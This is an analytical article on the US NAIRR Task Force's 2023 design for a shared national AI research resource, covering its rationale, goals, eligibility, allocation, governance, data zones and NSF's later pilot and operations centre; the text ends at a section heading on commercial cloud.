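# The NAIRR Task Force's Final Report of January 2023: Its Design for a Shared US AI Research Resource

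## Why the resource was proposed and what it was meant to achieve

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is a shared national infrastructure meant to give US researchers, teachers and students the computing power, data, software and training they need for work on artificial intelligence (AI). The NAIRR Task Force, a federal advisory committee, set out the design in *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, which it sent to the President and Congress in January 2023. The Task Force estimated the cost at about $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most academic computer science in the United States, began a smaller pilot a year later.

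### The mandate and the committee

Congress set up the Task Force through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The Task Force had to judge whether a NAIRR was feasible and advisable, and to propose a roadmap for establishing and sustaining one. The Act listed nine matters for the roadmap to cover, including goals and metrics for success, ownership, governance, security, civil rights, barriers to the use of government data, and long-term funding.

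According to NSF, the law also required the task force to have 12 technical experts, four each from government, universities and private organisations, with NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) as co-chairs. The members included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, Andrew Moore of Google Cloud and Dan Stanzione of the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Moore and Stanzione worked for organisations that could expect to supply computing to a NAIRR, so they had both relevant experience and an interest in what the task force recommended.

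The NAIRR Task Force held 11 public meetings between July 2021 and January 2023. The first seven led to an interim report in May 2022, and the members voted on the final text at the last meeting, on 13 January 2023. The task force heard from 65 experts and received 84 responses to its first public request for information and 24 to its second. Most of this input came from companies, universities, laboratories and advocacy groups. A listening session for the general public in June 2022 drew 48 people, eight of whom spoke. It was scheduled for two hours but ended after 55 minutes. The White House announced the final report on 24 January 2023, and the task force dissolved that April, as the law required.

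The Act defines the NAIRR as a system for "researchers and students across scientific fields and disciplines". It must offer them computing, a research environment with teaching tools and user support, and public, AI-ready datasets from inside and outside government. The data must be "co-located" with the computing, meaning stored close to the machines that process it, because moving very large files is slow and expensive. The Task Force also wanted a secure zone for legally protected data, which goes beyond the Act's definition because such data is not public.

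In the plan, *cyberinfrastructure* means computers, data, software and networks for research, together with the institutions and experts behind them. A *federated system* is a set of separately run resources that work together by following common protocols. In such a system, a chemist at a small college could sign in once, find a dataset that a federal agency maintains, and run a model on a supercomputer at a university in another state. The agency and the university would each still run their own equipment.

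### The argument from unequal access

The case for the NAIRR starts from the claim that research at the frontier of AI depends on large amounts of computing power and data. The NAIRR Task Force quoted published estimates of the cost of training language models. A model with 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) cost about $50,000 to train, and one with 1.5 billion, about 14 times as many, cost about $1.6 million, or 32 times as much. OpenAI's GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020. Plenty of useful AI research needs far less computing power and data, but the premise is hard to dispute because the Task Force claimed only that progress at the frontier is "often" tied to such resources.

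The Task Force also claimed that large firms, rich universities and national laboratories hold most of these resources, relying on the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. In making this case, it gave no figures comparing the computing available to a typical university group with that of a company laboratory. The closest evidence is in the budget chapter, which mentions that one agency's research computers were oversubscribed by about 125 percent. That figure shows that demand exceeded supply on those machines, but not who went without access.

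As evidence of economic harm, the Task Force cited private investment in AI, which more than doubled between 2020 and 2021 to about $93.5 billion while the number of new companies fell. It called the resulting impact on US innovation and growth "evident", which is too strong. Computing could have become a barrier to entry, but the same pattern would appear if investors had moved towards larger, later deals in companies they already knew. The Task Force took the figure from Stanford's AI Index for 2022 and did not specify whether it covers the United States or the world, which matters for an argument about the American economy. It also cited a "brain drain" of leading researchers from universities to a small set of corporations, but researchers could plausibly make that move for salaries as well as for better machines.

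NSF still says the divide exists. Its call for proposals to run the NAIRR, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), states that many researchers and educators lack the access they need. An undated NSF leaflet, *NAIRR Tri Fold Brochure*, describes the necessary resources as "increasingly out of reach for most colleges and universities". NSF supports neither statement with measurements, and it is in charge of the programme meant to narrow the divide, so both are best read as the programme's rationale. Establishing the size of the divide today requires separate evidence.

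The argument is weakest where it claims that unequal access leads to a narrow research community. The NAIRR Task Force reported that among US residents who earned AI doctorates in 2020, about 51 percent were non-Hispanic White, 30 percent Asian, 7 percent Hispanic and 2 percent Black or African American. Hispanic people made up 18.9 percent of the population and Black people 13.6 percent. Women earned about 20 percent of AI doctorates in North America.

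These figures show an imbalance but don't establish that a shortage of computing caused it, and some of them suggest other causes. Women earned about 20 percent of doctorates both in AI and in computer science as a whole. If scarce computing were keeping women out, one would expect a wider gap in AI, which generally needs more computing. (The comparison is rough, since AI specialists made up about a quarter of the larger group.) The timing also fits that explanation poorly. Most people who finished a doctorate in 2020 had chosen their field around the middle of the previous decade, well before GPT-3, and the share of women hardly changed over ten years in which the field's computing needs grew enormously.

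The Hispanic and Black shares of AI doctorates were lower in 2020 than in 2010, which fits the Task Force's argument. But the causes could instead be who takes a computer science degree, or who can afford to live on a student stipend for five or six years. A proper test would compare students in similar departments with and without good access to computing power, and the Task Force cited no such study.

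The Task Force made a stronger claim about access and diversity in the report's appendices than in its introduction. It wrote in the introduction that uneven access had "contributed to a lack of diversity in the field". In the appendices, it wrote a draft bill for Congress to adopt, which states that lack of access "has resulted in insufficient diversity". The evidence supports neither claim well, and it supports the second much less than the first.

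The Task Force argued that a narrow research community leads to narrow ideas and biased systems. This argument was already in place in May 2022, when the heads of NSF and OSTP introduced the interim report with the line that "it matters who is developing AI technologies". In support, the final report cites, among other work, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 study of commercial gender-classification software, which found unequal accuracy across groups. Such work is good evidence that biased systems exist. It is plausible that a more varied set of developers would have built better ones, but that is harder to settle.

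The NAIRR Task Force meant a shared public resource to correct these problems. It wanted the NAIRR to provide training and user support as well as hardware, and it suggested separately funded agency programmes to bring new researchers into the field. The Task Force seems to have tacitly admitted that free computing time would not by itself change who takes up AI research.

It is unproven that wider access to computing would make the profession more diverse, but much of the case for the resource does not depend on that. Researchers of any background need enough computing to train a large model or to check a company's experiment by repeating it. The Task Force also cited competition with China. Authors based in China had overtaken US authors in citations of AI journal articles, and China was filing far more AI patent applications. US authors still led in citations of conference papers, and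 the United States had been granted more AI patents than any other country. Wider access would help the United States compete if it produced more good research.

### Four goals and how to measure them

The overall objective was to "strengthen and democratize the U.S. AI innovation ecosystem" while protecting privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The NAIRR Task Force divided this objective into four goals it called measurable, and gave sample metrics for each in an appendix. The table shows two of these metrics for each goal.

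| Goal | Two of the sample metrics |
|---|---|
| Spur innovation | Startups founded by NAIRR users; "groundbreaking" publications and patents traceable to users |
| Increase diversity of talent | Number and share of people from underrepresented or underserved groups in AI research and jobs; types of institution that AI researchers and NAIRR users come from |
| Improve capacity | Number of people paid from AI grants or working in AI jobs; number of people using the NAIRR for education and training |
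| Advance trustworthy AI | Tools for trustworthy AI developed with the NAIRR; share of AI publications that deal with ethics, trustworthiness or effects on society |

The Task Force set no targets for these metrics and left the choice of performance indicators to the bodies that would govern the NAIRR. The goals were therefore measurable, but nobody had yet decided what result would count as success. Somewhat surprisingly, the metrics listed under capacity cover people, firms, jobs and publications, while the amount of computing available appears in a different table, among the NAIRR's immediate outputs.

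The Task Force asked for a *theory of change*, a causal map of how a programme's spending is supposed to achieve its goals. Inputs, such as federal money and existing supercomputers, support activities, such as competitions to choose suppliers. These activities lead to outputs, including processor hours and available datasets. The outputs should produce medium-term outcomes, such as people taking up AI research for the first time, and eventually broader impacts on science and the economy. If the map is written early, evaluators know which data to collect and where to look if the programme disappoints. For example, plenty of processor hours but no new researchers would suggest that something other than a lack of computing had been holding people back.

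Evaluators would follow the same order, looking first at inputs, activities and outputs, adding outcomes in years four to six, and turning to broader impacts in years seven to nine. Because the initial budget covers six years, Congress would have to decide whether to renew the funding before anyone had assessed the impacts that justified it.

The Task Force also wanted evaluators to compare results, as far as possible, with a *counterfactual*, an estimate of what would have happened without the NAIRR. This is sound advice, because AI was growing quickly anyway and almost any count of papers, jobs or companies would have risen. The Task Force suggested making the estimate either by projecting trends from before the NAIRR or by following a comparable discipline that had no dedicated, federally funded cyberinfrastructure. Neither method is easy to use, because projections from 2022 would have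 missed most of what has happened in AI since, and it is hard to name another discipline that resembles AI closely enough.

Selection also makes the resource's effect hard to measure with metrics such as startups founded, because people with excellent records often found companies without help. Suppose a thousand people apply to use the NAIRR and reviewers admit the 200 with the best records. Five years later, 20 of those 200 have founded companies (10 percent), compared with 24 of the 800 rejected applicants (3 percent). Those figures would look very good in an annual report. But if 18 of the 200 would have founded companies without the NAIRR, the resource added only two. It accounts for one percentage point of the seven-point gap, and the reviewers' choice of strong applicants accounts for the other six.

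The Task Force's two proxy measures do not solve this problem if only users are counted. Comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected would come closer. Judging a manager on startups also creates an incentive to admit people who were likely to succeed anyway, many of whom will already be at well-equipped universities. Small firms with federal research grants would also be eligible, so some users would already have a company when they joined.

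### How NSF words the goals now

All four goals have changed since 2023, and the second, on diversity, has changed the most. In its 2025 call for proposals, NSF replaced "increase diversity of talent" with expanding the AI workforce and training new researchers and educators. It changed "spur innovation" to accelerating discovery and innovation, both in AI and with its help. The capacity goal now also covers integrating and using public and private resources, and "AI interpretability, security, and trust" has replaced "trustworthy AI". None of NSF's suggested metrics is demographic. They still include startups, along with patents, students served, geographic reach within the United States and the share of papers at leading AI conferences that acknowledge the NAIRR.

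The older language lasted until at least the summer of 2024. That July, NSF described the pilot as an effort to "promote and diversify" AI education and workforce development. In August, AIwire (2024), a trade publication, carried a notice that the pilot's classroom programme was meant to "increase the diversity of talent in AI". NSF gave no reason for the rewording in the new call. Politics is an obvious explanation, since the presidency changed hands in January 2025, between those notices and the call. But NSF's undated brochure has almost the same new list, so the rewording may be somewhat older than the call.

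NSF has kept the new wording and listed the same four goals in July 2026, though it also kept an aim of reaching "nontraditional research and learning communities" and an OpenAI offer of model access for historically Black colleges and minority-serving institutions. When it announced an operations centre for the NAIRR in September 2026, NSF spoke of national research capacity, American leadership and participation by more institutions across the country. According to its *Super Intelligence* page, the agency is also adopting "super intelligence" as the name of the field in its communications, under an executive order of 29 September 2026.

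Dropping the diversity goal removes the claim for which the Task Force had the least evidence, but it also removes a useful check on whether the NAIRR narrows the access divide. One of the old diversity metrics was the type of institution that users come from. Geographic reach is a poor substitute for that metric, since a programme could serve every state and still give most of its computing to the best-equipped university in each.

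## Who could use it, who would decide and who would run it

### Eligible users

Who could use the NAIRR would partly determine how far it could narrow the access divide. The NAIRR Task Force expected three groups of users. Researchers would include people who advance AI, people who study its effects on society, and people who apply it in another field "while also furthering AI itself". Educators would use NAIRR tools in demonstrations, homework and exercises. Students could come from community colleges, four-year colleges, graduate schools or retraining programmes. Read strictly, the definition of a researcher excludes a biologist who runs an existing model on new data without advancing AI. NSF's current goals suit such a user better because they also include AI-assisted discovery.

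Users would also have to work or study at an eligible organisation. The Task Force listed US academic institutions, nonprofits, federal agencies, research centres that contractors run for the government (such as Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory), and state, local and tribal agencies. It also included small businesses, but only those with federal research funding, chiefly from the Small Business Innovation Research programme and its sister programme for technology transfer. State, local and tribal agencies are missing from the shorter list in the chapter on allocation and from the Task Force's draft bill. That looks like an oversight, and the bill would have let NSF and the White House AI office add other categories.

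The NAIRR Task Force worded the basic rule on eligibility in two ways. In the executive summary, users should be "U.S.-based or affiliated with U.S. organizations", but in the chapter on users they should be "U.S.-based and affiliated" with one. Under the first version, ordinary users would include a programmer in Ohio who belongs to no institution, a scientist in Boston who works for a foreign university, and a University of Texas professor who is spending the year in Berlin. The second would exclude all three. The Task Force probably meant the stricter version, because the draft bill also uses "and" and requires the institution to be in the United States. Neither version mentions citizenship, so a foreign doctoral student at a US university would qualify unless US sanctions applied.

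A community-college class could clearly use the resource. Its teacher and students both belong to the intended user groups, and the Task Force sized the smallest type of allocation for one class over one semester.

A nonprofit that audits AI systems also qualifies, since the Task Force counted auditing among the fields of research it hoped to support. Its commercial work might not qualify. Certifying a product for a paying company would look less like research, and the Task Force did not intend the NAIRR's testbeds for validating commercial products.

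A startup without a federal grant would not qualify for ordinary free access. Venture capital would not disqualify it, because the Task Force's draft bill would waive a rule under which venture-funded firms can lose their small-business status. The startup could apply for a grant, pay for computing time, or ask for the limited access that the Task Force allowed to outsiders doing research in the public interest. Requiring a grant means the NAIRR doesn't have to vet companies. But the requirement fits poorly with the Task Force's complaint that the number of new AI companies was falling, since founders would have to win federal money before they could get free computing.

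A researcher at a large technology company could also buy time or ask for public-interest access. The NAIRR Task Force suggested that companies might instead contribute tools, data, models or computing in exchange for access to NAIRR resources. A large company would have little use for the NAIRR's processors, but it might well want the data.

### Getting an allocation

Users would receive credits to spend on computing time, storage, data access or other services at rates based on cost. Downloading data or a model from a repository would be free. Federal agencies would hand out some of the credits, and the rest would come from the Operating Entity, the non-government organisation in charge of daily operations.

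Each participating agency would have a cap on its credits. The NAIRR Task Force suggested basing the cap on factors such as how much AI research the agency supports, what resources it contributes and how many requests it receives. Within the cap, the agency would choose the recipients. For example, an agency funding a study of tumour scans could add credits to the research grant, and the Operating Entity would deduct them from the agency's total. The researcher would get money and computing through a single review, and so wouldn't risk winning a grant without the machine time to carry it out. An agency without the staff to choose recipients itself could send its applicants to the Operating Entity's reviewers.

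People who apply to the Operating Entity directly would usually begin with a "startup request" for a small first allocation. They would fill in a simple form to show they are eligible and describe their project, and staff would answer in less than two weeks. Successful applicants would get about $1,000 worth of computing time and storage, typically for a year, with the option to renew. For a class of 25, that is $40 a student. Training even the smallest language model in the Task Force's cost examples took about 50 times the whole allocation.

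Anything bigger would need a research request, a proposal describing the work, its existing funding and the computing it needs. Panels of peer reviewers would meet every quarter to judge these requests. They could accept, reject or reduce a request, or send the applicant to a different machine. The Operating Entity would limit the size and length of awards according to the capacity available. Because it is hard to predict how much computing an AI project will use, users could ask for supplements, advances or transfers later. They could also buy credits beyond the free allocation if the NAIRR had spare capacity, and the income could pay for expansion.

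Closer scrutiny of large requests is sensible, but a request can exceed $1,000 and still be too small to justify a full proposal. A teacher at a small college who needed $3,000 for a summer project would have to write one for a quarterly panel, and would wait about three months after just missing a meeting. Asking about existing funding helps reviewers judge whether a project is viable, but it may also favour people who already have grants, and they would also receive most of the agencies' credits. The NAIRR Task Force wanted particular attention paid to underserved communities, but it left open how the agencies and the Operating Entity would divide the credits. For a researcher without a grant, that split could matter more than any of the review criteria. The Task Force also suggested that a public university might add its own computers to the NAIRR in return for extra computing time for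 its researchers, which would enlarge the pool but reward universities that already have computers.

The Task Force reserved 5 to 10 percent of total resources for the Operating Entity's leaders to allocate at their discretion. It had emergencies in mind, such as the arrival of COVID-19, when waiting for the next panel would take too long.

### Conditions of use and advice on safety

Users would have to complete training on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties before getting access, and renew it every year. A short classroom exercise might need only a lighter version. The Operating Entity would work with an Ethics Advisory Board on criteria for judging proposed projects and resources by their effects on those rights, and would publish the criteria.

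In its interim report of May 2022, the NAIRR Task Force wanted an ethics review process to vet every resource and the research done with it. For research, the final plan calls for criteria and mechanisms but does not explicitly require every project to pass an individual review. A full ethics review would hardly be practical for a $1,000 request that staff must answer within two weeks.

A public register would list each project's team, data, research questions, methods and expected results, so outsiders could see who was getting credits, including those from the discretionary reserve. But researchers may not want to publish their questions and methods before doing the work, and small companies may be even more reluctant. The NAIRR Task Force exempted grant-funded small businesses from its open-source requirements but not from the register.

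These conditions mainly concern people whose data researchers use or whom a biased system might treat unfairly. Some comments on the interim report also addressed access to AI models and their risks. OSTP and NSF's *Initial Findings and Recommendations of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2023) collects 23 responses, one fewer than the Task Force listed. The Task Force's list includes the AI company Anthropic, a group of five researchers including Yonadav Shavit and Samuel Bowman, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an Oxford nonprofit.

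GovAI's *Submission to the Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing Initial Findings* recommended giving researchers access to pre-trained models through an application programming interface (API). Researchers would send queries to a model that stays on its owner's computers, so the owner could watch for misuse and cut off access. GovAI wanted the NAIRR to build the infrastructure for this, let researchers spend their computing budgets on API access, and explore incentives for companies, academics and government agencies to offer their models. It also recommended addressing the risks from models developed with NAIRR resources.

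The final plan only partly provided for access to models. Users could spend credits on "other services", which might include API queries, and companies could contribute models, but the NAIRR Task Force planned no service like the one GovAI described. The NAIRR pilot has since come closer to GovAI's advice. By 2025, according to NSF, its private partners were contributing foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can adapt.

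The Task Force gave the Ethics Advisory Board the job of advising on "AI risks and blind spots". In the draft bill, it added safety to what application reviews should cover and asked for a process to audit research. But it set no size of training run above which extra safety checks would apply, and no procedure for a model found to have dangerous abilities. It is unclear whether the comments changed anything here, since the interim report already included ethics review.

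The Task Force also seems to have weakened its commitment to research on AI trustworthiness. In the interim report, it wanted to set aside some resources for this research. Stanford HAI's *Recommendations on Implementing Initial Findings and Recommendations* (2022) supported this, though the institute was hardly a detached adviser, since its co-director Fei-Fei Li sat on the Task Force. The final plan keeps trustworthy AI as a goal, but its allocation rules reserve no share of the credits for such research.

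### Sharing control among agencies

The NAIRR Task Force chose not to recommend giving the whole job to one agency. It feared that the agency would concentrate on its own mission and neglect researchers whom other agencies fund, even though having a single agency in charge would have made ownership and responsibility clear.

It therefore borrowed a model called cooperative stewardship from national physics facilities, including synchrotrons and neutron sources. A synchrotron drives electrons around a ring to produce intense X-rays, which scientists from many fields use at experimental stations along the ring. One agency, the steward, builds, runs and upgrades the core machine, and other agencies, companies and institutions help plan and pay for the stations. In the NAIRR, the home agency would likewise fund core operations such as the portal and user support, and many agencies would pay for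 the computers, datasets and other resources connected to them.

Unlike a synchrotron's steward, which controls the expensive machine that every station needs, the NAIRR's home agency would control only a small part of the hardware. A supercomputer would still work if its sponsor left the NAIRR, and the Task Force allowed agencies to withdraw when their membership came up for review every three years. The home agency would therefore have much less power over its partners than a synchrotron's steward has, and the NAIRR would depend on Congress funding several agencies for the same purpose.

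A majority of the Task Force chose NSF as the home agency. The report cites NSF's ties with researchers across science and engineering, its experience of funding shared computing, and its work on education and diversity. It does not give the size of the majority or the minority's reasons. Those reasons would have been useful to see, since NSF had co-chaired the Task Force.

A Steering Committee of officials at about the level of a deputy or assistant secretary would set strategy, under the director of the White House's National AI Initiative Office. It would approve the budget and the choice of Operating Entity, and select the resource providers. A Program Management Office at NSF, with eight to ten federal staff, some on loan from other agencies, would carry out the committee's decisions and supervise the Operating Entity's contract. The Operating Entity would write the detailed policies,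 run the portal, support users and connect the providers. It could be a single organisation or a consortium of universities, companies and laboratories.

Suppose users keep running out of memory on the NAIRR's machines. The User Committee, which represents them, tells the Operating Entity, which recommends a new type of computer to the Steering Committee. The Program Management Office and the Operating Entity write a call for proposals, and several agencies provide the money. The Steering Committee or its delegates choose the winning proposal, an agency signs the contract, and the Operating Entity connects the machine to the portal. A delay at any stage holds up the computer. The Task Force planned such calls only every two years, which is slow for a field where hardware dates so quickly.

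Besides the User Committee, the Operating Entity would have a Science Advisory Board to follow the needs of different fields, a Technology Advisory Board for computing and data systems, and the Ethics Advisory Board. Each body would have six to eight members and meet at least twice a year, and none could overrule the Operating Entity. The Operating Entity would select the members after an open call, with input from federal officials. This is a weak arrangement for an ethics board that is supposed to handle complaints about the NAIRR. The Task Force's draft bill instead gave the final choice of members to the head of the Program Management Office, which would make the board somewhat more independent.

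The interim plan put a Board of Directors over the Operating Entity. The Task Force dropped the board because it and the Steering Committee could have given conflicting instructions. That is a fair reason, but the board might have given people outside government a formal share of control. Under the final plan, federal officials would make the binding decisions above the Operating Entity, and universities, companies and civil society groups would only advise.

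### The operations centre of 2026

The NAIRR Operations Center, which NSF announced in September 2026, is the closest thing so far to the Operating Entity. The San Diego Supercomputer Center at UC San Diego leads it, in collaboration with the Texas Advanced Computing Center at UT Austin. The award is worth $35 million over five years, according to the San Diego centre's own announcement, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). Frank Würthwein, who directs the San Diego centre, also directs the new one. Under NSF's 2025 call for proposals, NSF will review the work after 24 months and may renew the award for another five years.

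The table compares the Task Force's plan with the terms of the call and the award.

| | Operating Entity (2023 plan) | Operations centre (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | About $60 million a year | About $7 million a year on average |
| Allocations | Runs peer review and keeps agencies within their caps | Leaves allocations to the pilot's teams at first; proposes a plan within 12 months |
| Choice of resource providers | Helps to run the competitions; may buy some services directly | May not run competitions to select or fund resources |
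| Research computers | May operate some, but not all | May not acquire or operate any |
| Users' voice | Committee whose members the Operating Entity selects | Forum that elects its own chair and board |
| Leadership | One organisation or a consortium | One institution, plus at most one other to fill a gap in skills |

The centre's narrower job explains at least part of the difference in budget. The centre must send NSF a detailed plan within three months of the award, replace the pilot's website within 12 months, and complete any approved transfer of the pilot's other operations within 24 months. The elected forum gives users more independence than the Task Force proposed, but NSF's call does not require an ethics board. NSF mentioned only that it might form an advisory board for the whole programme.

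Control has also moved towards NSF. The Task Force wanted a committee of agencies to set the NAIRR's strategy, whereas NSF says its partner agencies can "provide input into the strategic direction". The Program Management Office is in NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure and "may" include people from other agencies. NSF named three programmes for the centre to coordinate with, on regional computing hubs, data systems and datasets, and all three are NSF's own. Decisions should be quicker with fewer agencies to consult, but one agency's priorities are now more likely to shape a national resource, a risk that worried the Task Force.

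Both universities had a member on the NAIRR Task Force: Michael Norman of UC San Diego and Dan Stanzione, who still heads the Texas centre. Würthwein also briefed the Task Force on ownership and governance at its August 2021 session. None of this is evidence of impropriety. NSF held a competition three years after the plan came out, and few institutions have comparable experience.

A more practical concern is that both supercomputing centres supply computing themselves. The operations centre's staff will help users choose among resources that are likely to include machines from the staff's own institutions, and they may later handle allocations too. Barring the operations centre from selecting or funding resource providers removes the most expensive conflict of interest. NSF wants the new portal to show users' fields and institutions. If it also showed which machines each project used, any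 favouritism would be easier to spot.

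## What the resource would contain

### The portal, the computers and the software

Users would reach nearly everything in the NAIRR through one portal, which the Operating Entity would either build or commission from a company that had built such sites before. The Task Force wanted people to sign in once and then search for data, pick a computer, submit a job and watch it run. A single account would show a team's total spending across its providers, with alerts as costs rose. Experienced users could type commands instead of using the web pages.

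Anyone could browse a separate public website without an account, including startup founders who did not qualify for free credits. It would list teaching materials, testbeds and AI datasets, with notes on each dataset's known problems and whether it had been retired.

Resource providers would supply the computers. The Task Force wanted university clusters (many linked machines that share a job), supercomputers and commercial cloud services. The mix would include ordinary processors and graphics processors (GPUs), with at least a terabyte of memory in each machine. Researchers could also connect edge devices, which process data where they collect it, such as forest cameras that identify animals. The plan calls for at least 18 providers of all kinds once the NAIRR is fully running. The balance between public machines and commercial cloud would depend on the results of funding competitions.

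At least one of the first systems would be experimental, built on something other than common processors, such as a new type of AI chip. The Task Force warned that users might have to adapt their programs to it.

A program that runs at one provider's centre often fails at another's because the second has a different version of some library. The Operating Entity would therefore bundle the open-source packages that AI researchers use most, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, into a standard environment for every provider to support. The NAIRR Task Force described this bundle as "containerized as a lightweight virtual machine", which mixes up two technologies, since a container uses its host's operating system while a virtual machine includes its own. A student could write a program on a college server that has the standard environment and then move it to a supercomputer with few changes. The bundle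 would help less on experimental machines, because software built for one kind of chip generally won't run on another.

### The data and where to keep it

The Operating Entity would mostly support existing data repositories and make their contents searchable in one place. It would sort datasets into tiers by the quality of their documentation, including their provenance (where the data came from and what people have done to it since). The NAIRR Task Force did not want the Operating Entity to invent its own data standards, because research communities were still developing theirs.

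The best-documented datasets would be "analysis-ready". Such a dataset has a structured format, a dictionary that explains every field, an account of how it was made, related code, summary statistics for checking quality, and a record of earlier uses. For example, a file of river levels might use −999 to mark a broken sensor. An analysis-ready version would explain this and state that the levels are in metres. Without that note, a user could train a flood model that treats −999 as a real river level. The Task Force would still accept rare or important data in a rougher state, hoping that other users would clean it up.

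Users would do much of this work through an *AI data commons*, a shared collection of data, code and models that they document, review and improve. The alternative was to hire a commercial AI marketplace, where users also contribute and review material but a company enforces the rules. The Task Force thought a commons would probably suit a federally funded resource better, but it wanted a trial before anyone committed to either. It suggested attracting contributors with public recognition or preferential access to the NAIRR.

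Those rewards may not be enough, since documenting data is slow work that does little for most academic careers. The Task Force wanted "substantial" resources for staff to help with curation, yet it budgeted $5 million of the Operating Entity's $60 million a year for data integration and curation, the smallest item in that budget. The $15 million for user support might also pay for some of these staff.

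The resource would quarantine flawed datasets and archive retired ones so that researchers could study their biases and test how models behave when trained on them. Archiving is a good idea for a collection of faces with too few dark-skinned women, but it is much harder to justify for illegally gathered photographs, where keeping the data continues the harm. The Task Force grouped legal, ethical and discriminatory problems together and did not say which datasets the archive should delete.

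The Task Force wanted data kept beside the computers where possible, which would save users the time of copying large files. Copying ten terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 22 hours, even if nothing slows it down. At 100 gigabits per second, a speed that some research networks offer, it takes 13 minutes. Storing data near the computers therefore matters most to people at colleges with ordinary connections, whom the NAIRR was meant to help, though for the largest collections it matters to everyone. The National Library of Medicine had more than 36 petabytes of genetic sequence data on two commercial clouds, and copying that over a one-gigabit line would take about nine years.

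### NSF's data awards of 2025 and 2026

NSF has since funded data systems through Integrated Data Systems and Services, a programme separate from the NAIRR. NSF promised at the programme's launch in August 2025 that the systems it funded "will be integrated into the NAIRR". When NSF (2026) announced $83 million in awards on 22 July, it described the programme more loosely as "complementing" the NAIRR.

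The two largest projects do have links to the NAIRR. The Morgridge Institute for Research in Wisconsin leads one, Fabric for AI-Driven Science, which will connect data repositories with computing resources, "including NAIRR" in NSF's description. The other, the National Data Platform, has $24.5 million over five years. Bruch (2026), in *National Data Platform Receives NSF Category I Award*, describes a network of connected computers, a catalogue of data and AI services, and a portal. The San Diego Supercomputer Center, which leads the NAIRR's new operations centre, also has a central role in this project, and Manish Parashar, who co-chaired the Task Force, is one of its leaders. The overlap should make the two systems easier to join, but one institution is now working on two national portals with similar functions, which could confuse users unless somebody merges them.

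With a smaller award, the universities of Arizona and New Mexico will build a platform in which an AI agent searches descriptions of research data and returns relevant material in minutes, according to *NSF awards $4.6M for AI platform speeding scientific discovery* (Pere, 2026).

So the awards serve the NAIRR mainly by connecting existing data. The rules in NSF's *Integrated Data Systems & Services (IDSS)* (2025) exclude the cost of permanently storing and curating research data, and NSF encouraged applicants to find partners or charge fees to pay for it. The gap the Task Force left in its curation budget therefore remains.

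When the programme launched, NSF chose ten datasets for teaching AI skills in the NAIRR pilot. Universities and research institutes supplied the datasets, which include sonar-style survey data on shipwrecks, microscope images of cells and a database of turbulent flows. They are useful for classes but do little to open up the government's own data, which Congress had specifically asked the Task Force to address.

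### Two zones for open and protected data

The Task Force divided the NAIRR into two zones because security rules strict enough for medical records would hinder classroom exercises. NAIRR-Open would favour ease of use. NAIRR-Secure would consist of one or more enclaves, which are closed computing environments for legally protected data such as health records. All providers in a zone would follow the same security rules. A specialised provider would run the secure zone, monitor its activity and obtain any formal security approval that a data owner required. The Task Force expected open data to come first, because the legal work on sensitive data takes longer.

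Protection would follow the *Five Safes*, a framework that splits the risk of using sensitive data into five parts.

| Part | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Safe projects | Reviewers approve the research |
| Safe people | Users win approval, sign security agreements and complete training, and staff monitor their access |
| Safe settings | A central platform enforces the security rules |
| Safe data | Safeguards reduce the risk that someone could identify a person |
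| Safe outputs | Staff evaluate and control whatever leaves the enclave |

To use restricted federal statistics, researchers must also apply through the Standard Application Process, which, under a 2018 law on evidence-based policymaking, provides a single portal and application for data from all the federal statistical agencies. The NAIRR would direct its users there and could not approve access itself. This avoids a second approval process, but researchers who get a NAIRR allocation quickly may still have to wait for the data.

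### Testbeds and training

An AI testbed is a simulated, live or blended environment for trying out AI systems. A *comparison testbed* measures methods against each other under the same conditions. For example, two teams might run their navigation programs through the same simulated hospital to see whose robot hits fewer beds. A *validation testbed* helps developers decide whether a complete system is ready for its next stage, such as moving from simulation to a supervised trial in a real corridor. The robot that did better in the comparison may still be too unsafe for that trial.

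The NAIRR Task Force limited validation to early research. The Operating Entity would mainly connect users to testbeds that others had built. Each testbed would probably need its own technical arrangements, so this part of the NAIRR would be less uniform than the rest.

The Operating Entity and the providers would teach people how to use the NAIRR, with tutorials for beginners, intermediate users and experts. The Task Force left general AI courses to universities because it considered them outside the NAIRR's main mission. The NAIRR would instead catalogue other people's teaching materials and host tools for using them, such as online notebooks that combine a textbook with code that students can run. This division of labour is sensible, since thousands of instructors already teach AI and few could explain the NAIRR's own machines. But a college with no AI instructor would still need someone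 to teach the class, even with the catalogue and a help desk.

### One project from login to release

Suppose a doctoral student in nursing wants to train a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from hospital records. She signs in to the portal with her university account, completes the privacy training and receives credits through her supervisor's grant. In the catalogue she finds the records of two million hospital stays. The description shows that access is restricted and that in 2019 one hospital changed how it recorded temperatures, which she will have to correct for. She writes her program in the standard software environment on NAIRR-Open and tests it on simulated patient records.

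To use real hospital records, a researcher needs permission from the hospitals as well as the NAIRR. Reviewers check the project, and the researcher's university signs a data use agreement that covers publication, ownership of any new datasets and disposal of the data when the project ends. A researcher who also wants restricted survey data from the National Center for Health Statistics must apply through the Standard Application Process.

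She then moves her program into NAIRR-Secure, where the hospitals have removed names and addresses from the records. The program needs few changes because the enclave supports the same software. She can train the model there, but she cannot download the records, and the provider monitors her activity.

Finally, she asks to take out a table of results and the trained model. Staff can check the table fairly easily. If one row describes a single 97-year-old man from a small county, they can merge it with another row before releasing the table. The model is harder to check because it can memorise parts of its training data and reveal them later. The Task Force required checks on everything that leaves the enclave but gave no method for checking a model. If staff approve the release, she can publish the model and add her code to the data commons for others to use.

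The risk continues after the release. The AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), which study the social effects of technology, warned the Task Force that companies could put models trained on the NAIRR to commercial uses that nobody had reviewed. They wanted the whole project paused until its privacy problems were solved. The Five Safes address part of that concern by controlling who uses the records and how, but they offer little protection against an insurer that later uses the published sepsis model to set prices.

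### The dispute over commercial cloud

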